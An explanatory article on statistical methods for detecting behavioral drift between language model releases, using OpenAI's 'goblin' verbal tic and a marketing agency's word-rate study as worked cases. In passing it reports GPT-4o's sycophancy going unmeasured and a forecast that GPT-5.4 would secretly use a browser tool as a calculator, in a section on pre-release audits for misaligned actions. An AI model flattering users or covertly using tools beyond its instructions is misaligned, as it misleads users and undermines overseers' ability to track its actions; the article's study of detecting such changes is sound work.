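# Statistical methods for detecting behavioral drift between successive language model releases

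## What changes between releases, and how text is counted and tested

Behavioral drift is a change, intended or not, in how a language model tends to respond from one release to a later one. A language model is a program that writes text piece by piece, drawing each piece from a probability distribution learned from examples. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google replace or adjust their models many times a year, and a new release can bring habits that nobody planned. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how OpenAI's models, from GPT-5.1 onward, mentioned goblins more and more often in their metaphors. Such a habit is an output regularity, meaning a word, phrase, sentence pattern or manner that recurs at a measurable rate. Analysts look for these regularities by comparing text from the new release with a baseline, usually text from the previous release.

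### What a release is

In the narrow sense, a release is a new set of weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine the probability of each next piece of text. The responses users see also depend on the company's system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before the user's message), settings and servers. The company can change any of these without changing the model's name.

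OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for early 2026 list several kinds of change. On January 10, the company shortened the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spends reasoning before it answers. It also lowered the "Extended" setting by mistake and restored it on February 4. On January 22, it changed the system prompt behind GPT-5.2 Instant's default personality. On March 16, it updated GPT-5.3 Instant, without renaming it, to cut down on teasers such as "You'll never believe…". The models that outside developers use through an application programming interface (API) can also change without a new name. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the model name "chat-latest" points to a snapshot that the company regularly replaces. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models* that Xiaomi replaced the model behind its MiMo-V2.6-Pro service on September 25, 2026 without renaming it.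 They advise testers to record the time of collection along with the model's exact name, the system prompt and the reasoning setting.

Serving software is the code that runs the weights. Engineers change it often and mostly without harm. In February 2026, for example, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster in the API without changing the weights. But a bug in serving software can look to users like a worse model. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) describes two such bugs. One degraded a small percentage of Claude Sonnet 4 requests from August 5 to September 4, 2025, and the other affected some Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5 requests from August 26 to September 5. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) adds that the company was running the service across three hardware platforms. Bugs in product code can have the same effect. In spring 2026,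 a faulty change to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning after a session had been idle for over an hour, and users complained that Claude was forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the wider run of complaints to this bug, a lower default reasoning effort and a new line in the system prompt, none of which involved the weights.

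Sampling settings, of which temperature is the best known, determine how the program picks the next piece of text from its probabilities. At a high temperature, unlikely words come up more often; at temperature 0, the program always takes the most probable next piece. Even at temperature 0, answers to the same prompt can differ. In an experiment from Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 1,000 runs of one unchanged Qwen model on the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 agreed for the first 102 pieces of text. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The answers differed because of server load. The number of requests that a server processes together affects the order in which it adds numbers, which changes the rounding errors and occasionally changes which of two nearly tied words is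 the most probable.

Lastly, the users change, and so do their requests. Suppose a word turns up in 5% of a model's fiction and 0.1% of its answers about code. If fiction grows from 10% of requests to 20%, and the rest are about code, the word's overall share rises from 0.59% to 1.08%, even though the model behaves as before. Testers usually avoid this problem with a prompt panel, a fixed set of prompts that they give to every release. But a panel can only reveal habits that its prompts provoke.

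### Whether anything changed, what changed, and whether it matters

Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, proposes that people who run a deployed model should ask "Has the system's behavior changed?" as well as whether each answer is good. Whether the behavior has changed, how it has changed, and whether the change matters are separate questions that need different evidence.

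For whether anything changed, a single number can be enough. *RADE* (2026), a framework for routing and escalating requests safely, defines one for systems whose outcomes fall into a few types, such as answering, abstaining or handing over to a person:

$$D = \frac{\text{number of test requests with } a_i \neq b_i}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of requests in the test set, and $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the types of outcome that the old and new versions choose for request $i$. $D$ is therefore the share of requests on which two successive versions choose differently. Because a model can also disagree with itself, $D$ has to be compared with how often a single version changes its answer when asked again. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites a comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 versions from 2023 in which these rates were 2.8% and 7.0%. A $D$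 of 5% could therefore exceed ordinary noise for one model but not for another.

When both versions answer and only the wording differs, $D$ does not show what changed, so particular features of the text have to be counted. Counts alone cannot show whether the change matters. A fall in teaser phrases in GPT-5.3 Instant after March 16 would register as drift, even though it was the purpose of the update. Wu and colleagues handle this by measuring both the share of responses that contain a pattern, which a script can count, and the share in which the pattern is unnecessary or out of place, which human annotators must judge.

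### Turning outputs into numbers

Models write in tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. Two models may split the same sentence differently, so studies of vocabulary usually count words. (Linguists also use "token" for each occurrence of a word.) A sequence of *n* adjacent words is an n-gram. "The little goblin ate the little cake" has seven words and six two-word n-grams, and "the little" appears twice. Counting longer n-grams catches stock phrases that counting single words misses, such as "if you want" at the end of an answer, but most longer n-grams are very rare. Researchers also have to decide how to treat plurals, capitals and punctuation, and use the same rules for both releases.

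Raw counts depend on how much text there is, so analysts convert them in one of two ways. The rate per million words is a term's occurrences divided by the total number of words, multiplied by a million. The share of responses is the number of responses that contain the term at least once, divided by the number of all responses. One measure can change much more than the other. If 1,000 responses of 200 words each contain "tapestry" four times, in four different responses, the rate is 20 per million words and the share is 0.4%. If the next release writes answers twice as long and uses the word at the same rate, the share doubles to about 0.8%. If instead one user in the original sample asks for an essay on medieval tapestries and the answer uses the word 30 times, that answer adds roughly 150 per million to the rate but only a tenth of a percentage point to the share. The share is usually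 the safer measure of a verbal habit, provided that the analyst also reports the length of the responses.

### Telling a change from chance

Kaplan asks whether a rise from 0.4% to 0.9% in a model's rate of misaligned answers is a real change. The same question arises if the word "tapestry" appears in 4 of 1,000 responses from the old release and 9 of 1,000 from the new one.

The null hypothesis is that both releases use the word at the same underlying rate. If so, each of the 13 responses containing the word was equally likely to come from either release, like 13 tosses of a fair coin. The p-value is the probability, under the null hypothesis, of a result at least as lopsided as the one observed. The probability of a split of 9 to 4 or worse, in either direction, is about 0.27, so a model that had not changed would produce a gap at least this large in more than a quarter of comparisons.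 The p-value is often misread as the probability that the null hypothesis is true.

By convention, many researchers call a difference significant when its p-value is below 0.05. If nothing has changed between releases, a significant result is a false positive, and this threshold allows one in up to one of every twenty such comparisons. Researchers can check for false positives directly by drawing two samples from one unchanged release and running the whole procedure on them, since any difference it flags must be false. Kaplan calls this a null test, and most published work on drift lacks one.

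Suppose the true rates are 0.4% and 0.9%. With 1,000 responses from each release, a test at the 0.05 threshold detects the difference only about one time in five. This probability of detecting a real change is the test's statistical power. It reaches 80%, a customary target, at a little over 4,000 responses per release, and about 99% at 10,000. Counts of 40 and 90 in 10,000 have a p-value below 0.0001, though the rates are the same as for 4 and 9 in 1,000. A small sample that shows "no significant difference" is therefore weak evidence that the rate is unchanged. By the usual 95% margin of error, the counts of 4 and 9 are compatible with anything from a slight fall to a rise of about 1.2 percentage points, and a report of "no change" should give that range.

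Effect size is how large the change is, regardless of sample size. Here it is half a percentage point, or a rate 2.25 times as high. It needs to be stated separately from the p-value because a large sample can make even a trivial change statistically significant. With ten million responses from each release, a move from 0.40% to 0.41%, which no reader would notice, has a p-value of about 0.0004.

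These calculations assume that responses are independent, which they often are not. Ten answers to one question about weaving will share vocabulary, so 100 prompts with ten answers each carry less information than 1,000 separate prompts. Kaplan asks each question in six paraphrases and treats the question, not the paraphrase, as the unit of analysis. He also cites an estimate that the margins of error in typical model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. A prompt panel recovers some precision because comparing two releases prompt by prompt largely cancels the differences among prompts. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) argues for these kinds of precautions in scored evaluations, and they apply to word counts too.

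### Regression evaluations

Developers mostly look for drift by running regression evaluations rather than by counting words. These are fixed sets of scored tasks, repeated on each new release to check that nothing measured has become worse. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a task as a test with set inputs and success criteria, a trial as one attempt at it, and a grader as the logic that scores the attempt. The pass rate should be near 100%, so that a drop signals a fault. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes freezing such a suite and rerunning it whenever the model, the prompt templates or the underlying documents change. The new text may differ from the old as long as it doesn't break a constraint, for example by adding a factual error or weakening a refusal.

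Well-chosen tasks reveal faults that an overall correctness score can hide. In a small manual trial across versions of Claude, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that one version wrote JavaScript where the task called for Python and that others added explanations to answers that were supposed to be code only. In the same trial, a database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one of them the next, which the paper interprets as a sign of a silent change in the infrastructure. That is possible, but one pass and one fail are weak evidence, because an unchanged model that succeeds on 90% of attempts will pass one day and fail the next 9% of the time.

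The deeper limit is that each grader scores only what its writer thought to check. A test that runs a program and checks the result gives the same score whether or not the accompanying explanation uses the word "tapestry". OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the company evaluated mathematics, coding, personality and safety before its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, but that none of its deployment evaluations tracked sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree. Small test sets are a further obstacle. Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 tasks, which is sensible for finding large faults, but a habit that shows in 0.9% of responses has only about a 36% chance of appearing at least once in 50 responses.

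### One chosen term, or all of them

A tester who suspects, before looking at the data, that the frequency of "tapestry" has changed can count the word in both samples and interpret the p-value without correcting for multiple comparisons. But such suspicions usually come from a user or employee who was irritated by the word, so habits that nobody has noticed go untested.

The alternative is to count every word and n-gram in both samples and see which differ most. This can reveal habits that no one suspected, but testing so many terms makes a small p-value weaker evidence of a real change. If 20,000 terms are common enough to test, a threshold of 0.05 will flag about 1,000 of them even when both samples come from the same unchanged model, and the most extreme of these will look very convincing. Corrections for multiple testing address this but reduce statistical power. Wu and colleagues recommend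 a simpler precaution: find candidate patterns in one sample and test them in another. This removes most of the false discoveries, but about 50 of the 1,000 would pass the same threshold again in fresh text, half of them with the difference in the opposite direction.

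## The goblins in GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5

OpenAI staff chose to count the word "goblin" because they and their users had noticed it. In its account of April 29, 2026, OpenAI contrasts the models' habit of mentioning goblins with ordinary model bugs, which show up as a falling evaluation score or a spiking training metric and point back to a specific change. The mentions increased over several releases without any such signal.

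### Release by release

OpenAI first counted uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI began looking into its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked colleagues to include both words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time.

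These percentages come from live ChatGPT use rather than a prompt panel, so changes in what users asked for could explain part of them. If the earlier period included Halloween, for instance, the comparison would understate the rise. The earlier rate may also have been high already. OpenAI acknowledges that the habit may have started before GPT-5.1, and Ace Linguist's *The Gremlins and Goblins in ChatGPT* (2026) supports this with the blogger's own chat history, where "gremlin" first appears on November 23, 2024, under GPT-4o, and "goblin" on March 27, 2025. One person's chats can't establish a rate, but they make it unlikely that the habit was new in GPT-5.1.

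GPT-5.4 brought a larger increase in March 2026, and this time users identified the word themselves. In the Hacker News post *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?*, the user pants2 reported finding "goblin" or "gremlin" in over half of their conversations. A second internal analysis found that the word was especially common in responses to users who had selected "Nerdy", one of several optional personalities. The system prompt for Nerdy described an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" and instructed the model to undercut pretension with playful language. OpenAI retired the personality in mid-March, and creature mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped.

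By then, GPT-5.5 was already in training. It never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did without Nerdy. Employees testing it in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, noticed immediately, and the company added an instruction to the tool's prompt. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) reports that the instruction forbids talk of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". Such an instruction suppresses the words in one product but doesn't change the model's weights. To address the cause, OpenAI removed the responsible reward from training and filtered training data that contained creature words.

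### The reward audit and the spread

The researchers found that reward by examining reinforcement learning. In this stage of training, a model writes answers to a task, one or more reward signals score them, and the training program makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The researchers used Codex to compare answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither. Comparing within a task matters because a task about folklore might produce both more goblins and higher scores. The signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the audited datasets, it gave higher scores to answers containing either word, a difference that OpenAI calls positive uplift.

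A reward unaffected by the words would show positive uplift in about half of the datasets. How surprising 76.2% is depends on the number of datasets, which OpenAI does not give. The smallest number that can produce this percentage is 21, with positive uplift in 16. With 21 datasets, such a reward would give a split at least this uneven, in either direction, about 2.7% of the time, and with 42, about 0.1% of the time. A result from 21 datasets would be only moderate evidence, since the researchers singled out this signal from an unstated number of others.

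The comparison also cannot separate the effect of the word "goblin" from that of a playful style. An answer that mentions a goblin is probably playful throughout, and the reward was meant to favor playfulness. Replacing "goblin" with "problem" in the same answer and scoring it again would show whether the word itself raised the score. This hardly matters for the drift, because training on the reward would make goblins more common in either case.

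The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, so it did not by itself explain goblins in answers without the prompt. Researchers therefore tracked how often goblins were mentioned with and without the prompt during training, and found that both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. The rates themselves could still differ greatly. For example, if mentions rose from 10 to 50 per 10,000 answers with the prompt, they would rise from 1 to about 5 without it.

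OpenAI describes a feedback loop that could reinforce the habit across models. The reward favors a playful style, and some of the favored answers contain the creature words, so the model learns to use those words more often. Developers reuse some of its answers in supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate sample responses, and the next model also learns the words from those examples. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin", which makes the loop plausible, but OpenAI does not say how much of GPT-5.5's increase came from them. Training a second copy of the model without those examples would have measured their effect.

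### What an overall average hides

Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its goblins. Dividing each group's share of the mentions by its share of the responses gives the two rates relative to the average:

$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5} = \frac{26.7}{0.342} \approx 78$$

Nerdy users therefore got about 78 times as many goblins per response as other users. The overall average was about one twenty-seventh of the Nerdy rate and three times the rate for other users.

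A change in the mix of users would also move such an average. If every Nerdy user had switched to other personalities and seen goblins mentioned at the usual rate for those personalities, total mentions would have fallen by about two thirds. The drop after mid-March is therefore not evidence that the weights had improved.

The changes between releases were just as uneven across personalities. OpenAI's chart shows that from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, mentions of "goblin" rose by 3,881% under Nerdy, 737% under Quirky, 265% under Friendly and 64% under Default, and fell under Efficient and Professional. If these percentages are changes in the rate per response, Nerdy's share of responses stayed at 2.5%, and all other responses changed as Default did, the overall rate would have risen to about 4.5 times its old level. The rate would have risen to 1.6 times its old level for Default users and 40 times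 for Nerdy users, with Nerdy accounting for about five sixths of the total increase.

The same assumptions help separate the prompt's effect from training's. A prompt that asks for playful language should produce some extra goblins in any model. If we work backward from the factor of 78, Nerdy responses under GPT-5.2 would have contained only about three times as many goblins as the rest. If the prompt was the same for both releases, something else must explain the growth from 3 to 78, and the reward is the obvious candidate.

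The chart fits less well with the finding from training. In training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt, but among users they rose 3,881% under the Nerdy personality and 64% under the Default personality. OpenAI does not explain the difference. The two measurements may cover different stretches of training, and answers without the Nerdy prompt are not necessarily like answers under the Default personality. The increase in GPT-5.5 is better evidence that the habit had spread, because no user ever ran that model with the Nerdy personality.

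### How many responses one rare word requires

OpenAI could count words across a vast number of real conversations. A tester outside the company, or inside it before a release, has to decide how many responses to collect. A short calculation gives that number for a single word chosen in advance.

The number of times a rare word appears in many independent responses roughly follows a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. If the expected count is 9, the standard deviation is 3, and the actual count will be from 6 to 12 about three times in four.

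Suppose the tester collects equally many responses from each release and pools the mentions. If nothing has changed, each mention is again a fair coin toss between the two. If the new rate is 2.75 times the old one, as it was for "goblin" after GPT-5.1, the probability that a mention comes from the new release is $p = 2.75/3.75$, or about 0.73. The tester needs enough tosses to tell this coin from a fair one. For 80% power at the 5% level, the usual approximation for the total number of mentions is

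$$N = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5} + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p - 0.5}\right)^2 \approx 34$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Of the 34 mentions, about 9 should come from the old release and 25 from the new one. An exact test needs slightly more mentions.

The number of responses needed to get 9 mentions depends on how common the word was, which OpenAI has not published. At an assumed rate of one mention per 10,000 responses, the tester needs about 90,000 responses per release. At one per 1,000, 9,000 would be enough. Detecting smaller increases takes many more responses, as the table shows. Its last row describes a hypothetical case in which a habit becomes ten times as common in 2.5% of responses and stays the same in the rest, which raises the overall rate by only 22.5%.

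| Change | New rate relative to old | Expected mentions in old sample | Responses per release, at an assumed 1 mention in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Goblin" after GPT-5.1 | 2.75 | 9 | 90,000 |
| "Goblin" under Default, GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | 1.64 | 50 | 500,000 |
| "Gremlin" after GPT-5.1 | 1.52 | 72 | 720,000 |
| Invented tenfold rise in 2.5% of responses | 1.225 | 340 | 3.4 million |

In the invented case, a tester who knew which personality to check would need only 10,000 responses per release with it switched on, rather than 3.4 million mixed ones, because detecting a tenfold rise takes only about one expected mention in the old sample. Testers who don't know which personality to check can run the panel once under each, which still takes far fewer responses than relying on the average, but they then need to correct for making several comparisons. Searching every word as well as every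 personality adds far more comparisons.

The calculation also assumes that mentions are independent, but mentions of goblins weren't. In one of pants2's chats, the word appeared three times in four messages. If mentions always came in threes, the count would vary more than a Poisson count, and the tester would need about three times as many responses. Counting each conversation at most once avoids treating repeated mentions in the same conversation as separate evidence.

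These sample sizes are far larger than those of an ordinary regression evaluation. Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 tasks. At the same assumed rate, a single run of 50 tasks would have a 0.5% chance of producing at least one mention of a goblin with the old release and a 1.4% chance with the new one. Reaching 90,000 responses would mean running each task 1,800 times, and repeated answers to the same 50 questions would reveal little about metaphors in other conversations.

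Samples of the necessary size exist. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a study of about 1.3 million conversations, in which researchers replaced the old model's last response with one from a newer model. The researchers also tried 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats. At the assumed rate, that smaller sample would contain about 10 mentions on average, barely enough to detect the rise in "goblin" and far too few for "gremlin".

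A much smaller experiment shows how easily a tester can miss a habit of this kind. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, an April 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, describes about an hour of trying to elicit goblins from five GPT models, with ten answers per model and prompt. One prompt asked what the model would want to discuss in a conversation about fantasy and adventure. Without a system prompt, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 each mentioned goblins in one answer, while GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never did. The author took the results as evidence against the idea that training on human feedback had caused the habit, and leaned toward a weak effect of coding personas. OpenAI later traced the habit to a training reward, but the reward was for a personality, whereas some people had suspected the raters' taste.

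Ten answers were too few to settle the question. A model that mentioned goblins in a quarter of its answers would still produce none in ten about 6% of the time, and a model that did so once in 10,000 would almost always produce none. The prompts were also a problem. When the author asked for a favorite word beginning with "g" and ending with "n", GPT-5.2 chose "goblin" eight times out of ten and GPT-5.5 never did, although their use of the word in conversation would suggest the opposite. The habit appeared in metaphors, and a one-word answer leaves no room for one. Ace Linguist suspects that a casual tone makes the models more likely to mention the creatures, having never seen them in Codex's responses to instructions given in an authoritative voice.

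Larger samples of ordinary conversation did show the increase. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* quotes Arena, a site where people compare models' answers, as confirming a rise in "goblin", "gremlin" and "troll" across GPT models in its traffic. No instruction suppressed the words there. The quoted statement gives no numbers, but it is useful confirmation because it comes from outside OpenAI and from a different group of users.

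### What OpenAI left out

OpenAI gives no absolute rates or error bars for the early figures, and does not say how many responses it counted. An increase of 175% could therefore be a rise from 4 mentions to 11, which chance might explain, or from 4,000 to 11,000. Chance is an unlikely explanation for a service as large as ChatGPT, and changes in who was using it and for what are a more serious concern. Without a rate, readers also can't tell whether the typical user saw the word "goblin" every week or once a year. Reports like pants2's don't help much, because people who see a word constantly are the most likely to post about it.

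Bogdanovici, in *How an RL glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture*, notes that the account also does not break mentions down by type of task or estimate how much the Nerdy prompt, the reward and the fine-tuning data each contributed. Some of the rise could also come from users who picked up the model's vocabulary and used it in their prompts. A prompt panel would rule out this last possibility.

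Users originally complained about overfamiliarity, but OpenAI reports no measure of it from before or after the fixes. Mentions of goblins were easy to count, but a model can stop mentioning goblins and remain just as overfamiliar.

OpenAI also does not explain how it found the other creatures. It says only that further investigation identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tic words, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate. A person or program must have checked the uses of "frog" in context, because a word count cannot separate metaphors from literal uses. If the search started from a list of animals and monsters, it could not have found a favorite adjective or a stock closing phrase. Keyness scores do not depend on such a list, because they rank every word by how far its frequency differs between two bodies of text.

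OpenAI's account ends by mentioning new tools for auditing model behavior but doesn't describe them. The closest later statement, from June 16, 2026, is about simulated deployment. It doesn't mention goblins or say whether the method uses those tools. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes the procedure. The team randomly samples recent conversations, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has the unreleased model write the next response. They then use an automated audit to look for new kinds of misbehavior, and a judge model (a language model that scores another model's outputs) to estimate how common each known kind will be. After release, they repeat the measurement on real conversations to check how accurate the forecasts were.

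The method would make rare words detectable before a release. OpenAI says it works for behaviors as rare as about one in 200,000 messages, a twentieth of the rate assumed above for goblins. The forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5, about the size of the increase in "gremlin" and well below the increase in "goblin". Some errors were much larger. Williams and colleagues forecast that GPT-5.4 would secretly use a browser tool as a calculator 1.7 times per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2.

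OpenAI says the same approach could measure any property of a model's responses, which would include its vocabulary. But so far it has reported results for 20 categories of disallowed content and misaligned action, and the audit for new behavior covered only misalignment. A "little goblin" in an otherwise good answer is neither disallowed nor misaligned, so an audit would have to include harmless habits to find it.

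## Word and phrase rates in successive GPT, Claude and Gemini versions

An audit that includes harmless habits has to count ordinary words, and Graphite, a digital marketing agency, has done this for ten models. *AI Tells* (Druck, 2026), by the agency's chief AI officer, compared 10,000 articles by human writers with 90,000 from nine GPT, Claude and Gemini models, each writing on the same 10,000 topics. A second report, also titled *AI Tells* (Graphite, 2026), came out on October 1 and added Claude Opus 5.5. Graphite sells search optimization and so benefits from attention to AI writing, but anyone can download its data and check the counts.

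According to the Ukrainian news report *Opus 5.5 любить повторювати користувачам «це важливо»* (Сизов, 2026), the human articles predate ChatGPT's release, and the models rewrote them from summaries. Every model received the same prompt, with no instruction to imitate people or avoid known habits, according to *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human* (Franzen, 2026). The study is therefore a very large prompt panel, but all its prompts ask for web articles.

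A model's habits can be quite different in other kinds of text. In Graphite's articles, Claude Opus 5 used em dashes about as often as people. The blog post *Opus 5 doesn't use em-dashes in code comments* describes one programmer's sessions, in which Opus 5 wrote double hyphens in comments where another Claude model, Fable, had written em dashes. A tester who counted only em dashes in those comments would wrongly conclude that Opus 5 had stopped using dashes.

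### What the agency found

Graphite calls a word, phrase or frame a "tell" if a model uses it at least twice as often as the human writers do, after adjusting for the amount of text, and if it meets minimum frequencies. A frame is a pattern with gaps of up to three words, such as "why _ matters".

By this definition, Druck found nearly 13,000 tells, 65% of which appeared in only one model family. GPT-6 Astra tends toward corrective phrases such as "rather than" and "not simply", Claude Opus 5 toward superlatives such as "single most", and Gemini 3.1 Pro toward formal transitions such as "furthermore". The entries overlap, so the number of separate habits is much smaller. For example, "this matters", "matters most" and "why _ matters" are three of Opus 5.5's tells, but they probably reflect one habit of telling readers that something is important.

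Astra has around 3,700 tells, slightly more than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Of all the tells found in either model, 45% are common to both, but the shared tells make up a larger percentage of each model's own list. If the two lists are about equally long, they share roughly 2,300 tells, so Astra kept about three fifths of Sol's. Sol uses "in addition" 14 times as often as Astra, and Astra uses "need not" 17 times as often as Sol.

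The Claude counts fall from 3,746 in Opus 4 to 3,059 in Opus 4.6, 2,666 in Opus 5 and 2,548 in Opus 5.5. The last drop is small, but the rates of some individual phrases changed greatly. Opus 5.5 writes "can help you" eight times as often as Opus 5, "is especially helpful" 12 times as often, and "is genuinely" one twenty-sixth as often. The em dash rate fell from 2.92 per 1,000 words to 0.015, which is about one em dash in every 67,000 words.

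Druck told Franzen that developers probably have targeted evaluations for the best-known tells. The em dash fits this guess, since it's the tell people complain about most. The study can't confirm the guess because it examines the models' articles and has no data on their training.

Graphite also calculated the divergence between each model's overall word frequencies and those of the human articles. It fell from 0.064 for Opus 5 to 0.052 for Opus 5.5, and rose from 0.101 for Sol to 0.109 for Astra. Such measures usually give most weight to common words, so a model can move closer to human writing overall and still overuse 2,548 expressions. Like the share of requests on which two versions disagree, the divergence can suggest a change but doesn't identify what changed.

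### What the twofold threshold controls

Graphite's online comparison reduces the risk of chance findings by including only words and phrases that appear in at least 250 articles from at least one source, and frames that appear in at least 120. Suppose a model uses a phrase in 250 of 10,000 articles and people use it in 125 of 10,000. If the underlying rates were equal, a difference this large would arise in fewer than one comparison in a billion. Sampling error alone is therefore very unlikely to produce many such differences, even in a search through a whole vocabulary.

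The same minimums exclude rare habits. If a model mentioned goblins once per 10,000 responses, the rate assumed earlier, Graphite's sample from that model would contain about one mention. The online comparison also leaves out any term that the human writers never used, because its ratio to the human rate would be infinite.

The ratio threshold excludes common words that a model overuses moderately. If a model used "however" 90% more often than people did, readers would see thousands of extra occurrences, but Graphite would not count the word as a tell. Very large ratios are imprecise. Graphite reports that Opus 5.5 uses "this matters" at 116 times the human rate. If the human articles contained the phrase five times, for example, sampling error in that count alone would make any ratio from about 50 to 360 plausible.

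For detecting drift, the main weakness is that the threshold compares each model with people rather than with the previous release. A phrase that falls only from 2.1 to 1.9 times the human rate drops off the list, while one that rises from 5 to 100 times still counts as a shared tell. Chance also moves terms across the threshold. A model whose true rate for a phrase is exactly twice the human rate has an even chance of exceeding the threshold in any one sample. Two samples from this same model, compared with the same human articles, would share somewhat under 60% of such borderline tells. Most tells are probably not that close to the threshold, so much of the turnover between Sol and Astra is likely real, but the 45% figure doesn't measure how much.

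The downloadable articles allow a better comparison, topic by topic. Suppose Sol uses a phrase in 500 articles and Astra in 600, and both use it on 400 of the same topics. Those 400 topics don't help determine which model favors the phrase. On the other 300 topics, only one model uses it, Sol on 100 and Astra on 200. If the models were equally likely to use the phrase, each of these 300 would be a fair coin toss, and a split of 200 to 100 is 5.8 standard errors from even. Comparing the totals of 600 and 500 as though the two sets of articles covered unrelated topics gives a difference of only about 3 standard errors.

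### Log-likelihood: how strong the evidence is

Corpus linguists, who study language through large collections of text, use several formulas to calculate keyness scores. These formulas can compare two releases directly, without a sample of human writing.

The most widely used formula, Dunning's log-likelihood statistic (G²), measures the strength of the evidence for a difference. In *Accurate Methods for the Statistics of Surprise and Coincidence* (1993), Dunning objected that much statistical work on text assumed a normal distribution without justification. The assumption fails for rare events, and rare words make up a large fraction of real text. Suppose a word occurs 100 times in a baseline of 100 million words and once in a 10,000-word sample from a new release. At the baseline rate, a sample of this size would contain the word about 1% of the time. Pearson's chi-squared test, which relies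 on the normal approximation, gives a score of 97, equivalent to a probability far below one in a billion. G² gives 7.2, equivalent to a probability of about 0.7%.

G² compares two explanations of the counts. One gives both releases the same underlying rate, and the other gives each release the rate observed in its own text. The second explanation always fits at least as well, and G² is twice the logarithm of how many times more probable it makes the data. Paul Rayson and Roger Garside popularized a short version for comparing two corpora in 2000:

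$$G^2 = 2\left(a\ln\frac{a}{E_1} + b\ln\frac{b}{E_2}\right), \qquad E_i = N_i\,\frac{a+b}{N_1+N_2}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the term's counts in the old and new release, $N_1$ and $N_2$ are the total word counts, and $E_1$ and $E_2$ are the term counts expected if the rates were equal. A count of zero adds nothing to the sum. For a single term chosen in advance, a G² above 3.84 has a p-value below 0.05, and one above 15.13 has a p-value below 0.0001.

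Take a million words from each release, and a word that rises from 20 occurrences to 55. This is the same 175% increase that OpenAI found for "goblin" after GPT-5.1. The expected count is 37.5 for each release, so

$$G^2 = 2\left(20\ln\frac{20}{37.5} + 55\ln\frac{55}{37.5}\right) = 2(-12.57 + 21.06) \approx 17.0$$

A word about as common as "in" might rise from 20,000 uses to 20,900. The expected count is 20,450, and G² is about 19.8. (Dunning's full version, which also includes the counts of all other words, gives 20.2.) The second word therefore ranks higher, although it rose by only 4.5%. A reader would probably not notice 45 extra uses in every 1,000, but with counts this large, a 4.5% rise is very unlikely to be chance.

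G² also grows with the amount of text. With ten million words per release and the same rates, the scores would be 170 and 198. G² values from studies with different sample sizes therefore aren't directly comparable.

### Log ratio: how large the change is

The linguist Andrew Hardie proposed a measure of size alone, the log ratio:

$$\text{log ratio} = \log_2\frac{b/N_2}{a/N_1}$$

Each point represents a doubling, and negative values represent declines. The rarer word scores $\log_2(55/20) = 1.46$ and the common one $\log_2(20{,}900/20{,}000) = 0.06$, which reverses their order. Graphite's comparisons between releases can be converted directly to this scale.

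| Term | Releases compared | Change in rate | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "need not" | GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra | 17 times as high | 4.1 |
| "in addition" | GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra | one fourteenth | −3.8 |
| "is especially helpful" | Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 | 12 times as high | 3.6 |
| "can help you" | Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 | 8 times as high | 3.0 |
| "is genuinely" | Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 | one twenty-sixth | −4.7 |
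| em dash | Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 | about 1/195 | −7.6 |

The log ratio does not account for how often a word occurs. A word that goes from 2 occurrences to 16 has the same score, 3.0, as one that goes from 2,000 to 16,000. A word absent from the old release's output has an infinite score, so analysts often replace the zero with 0.5. Sorting a vocabulary by log ratio therefore fills the top of the list with names and misspellings that occurred a few times in one sample.

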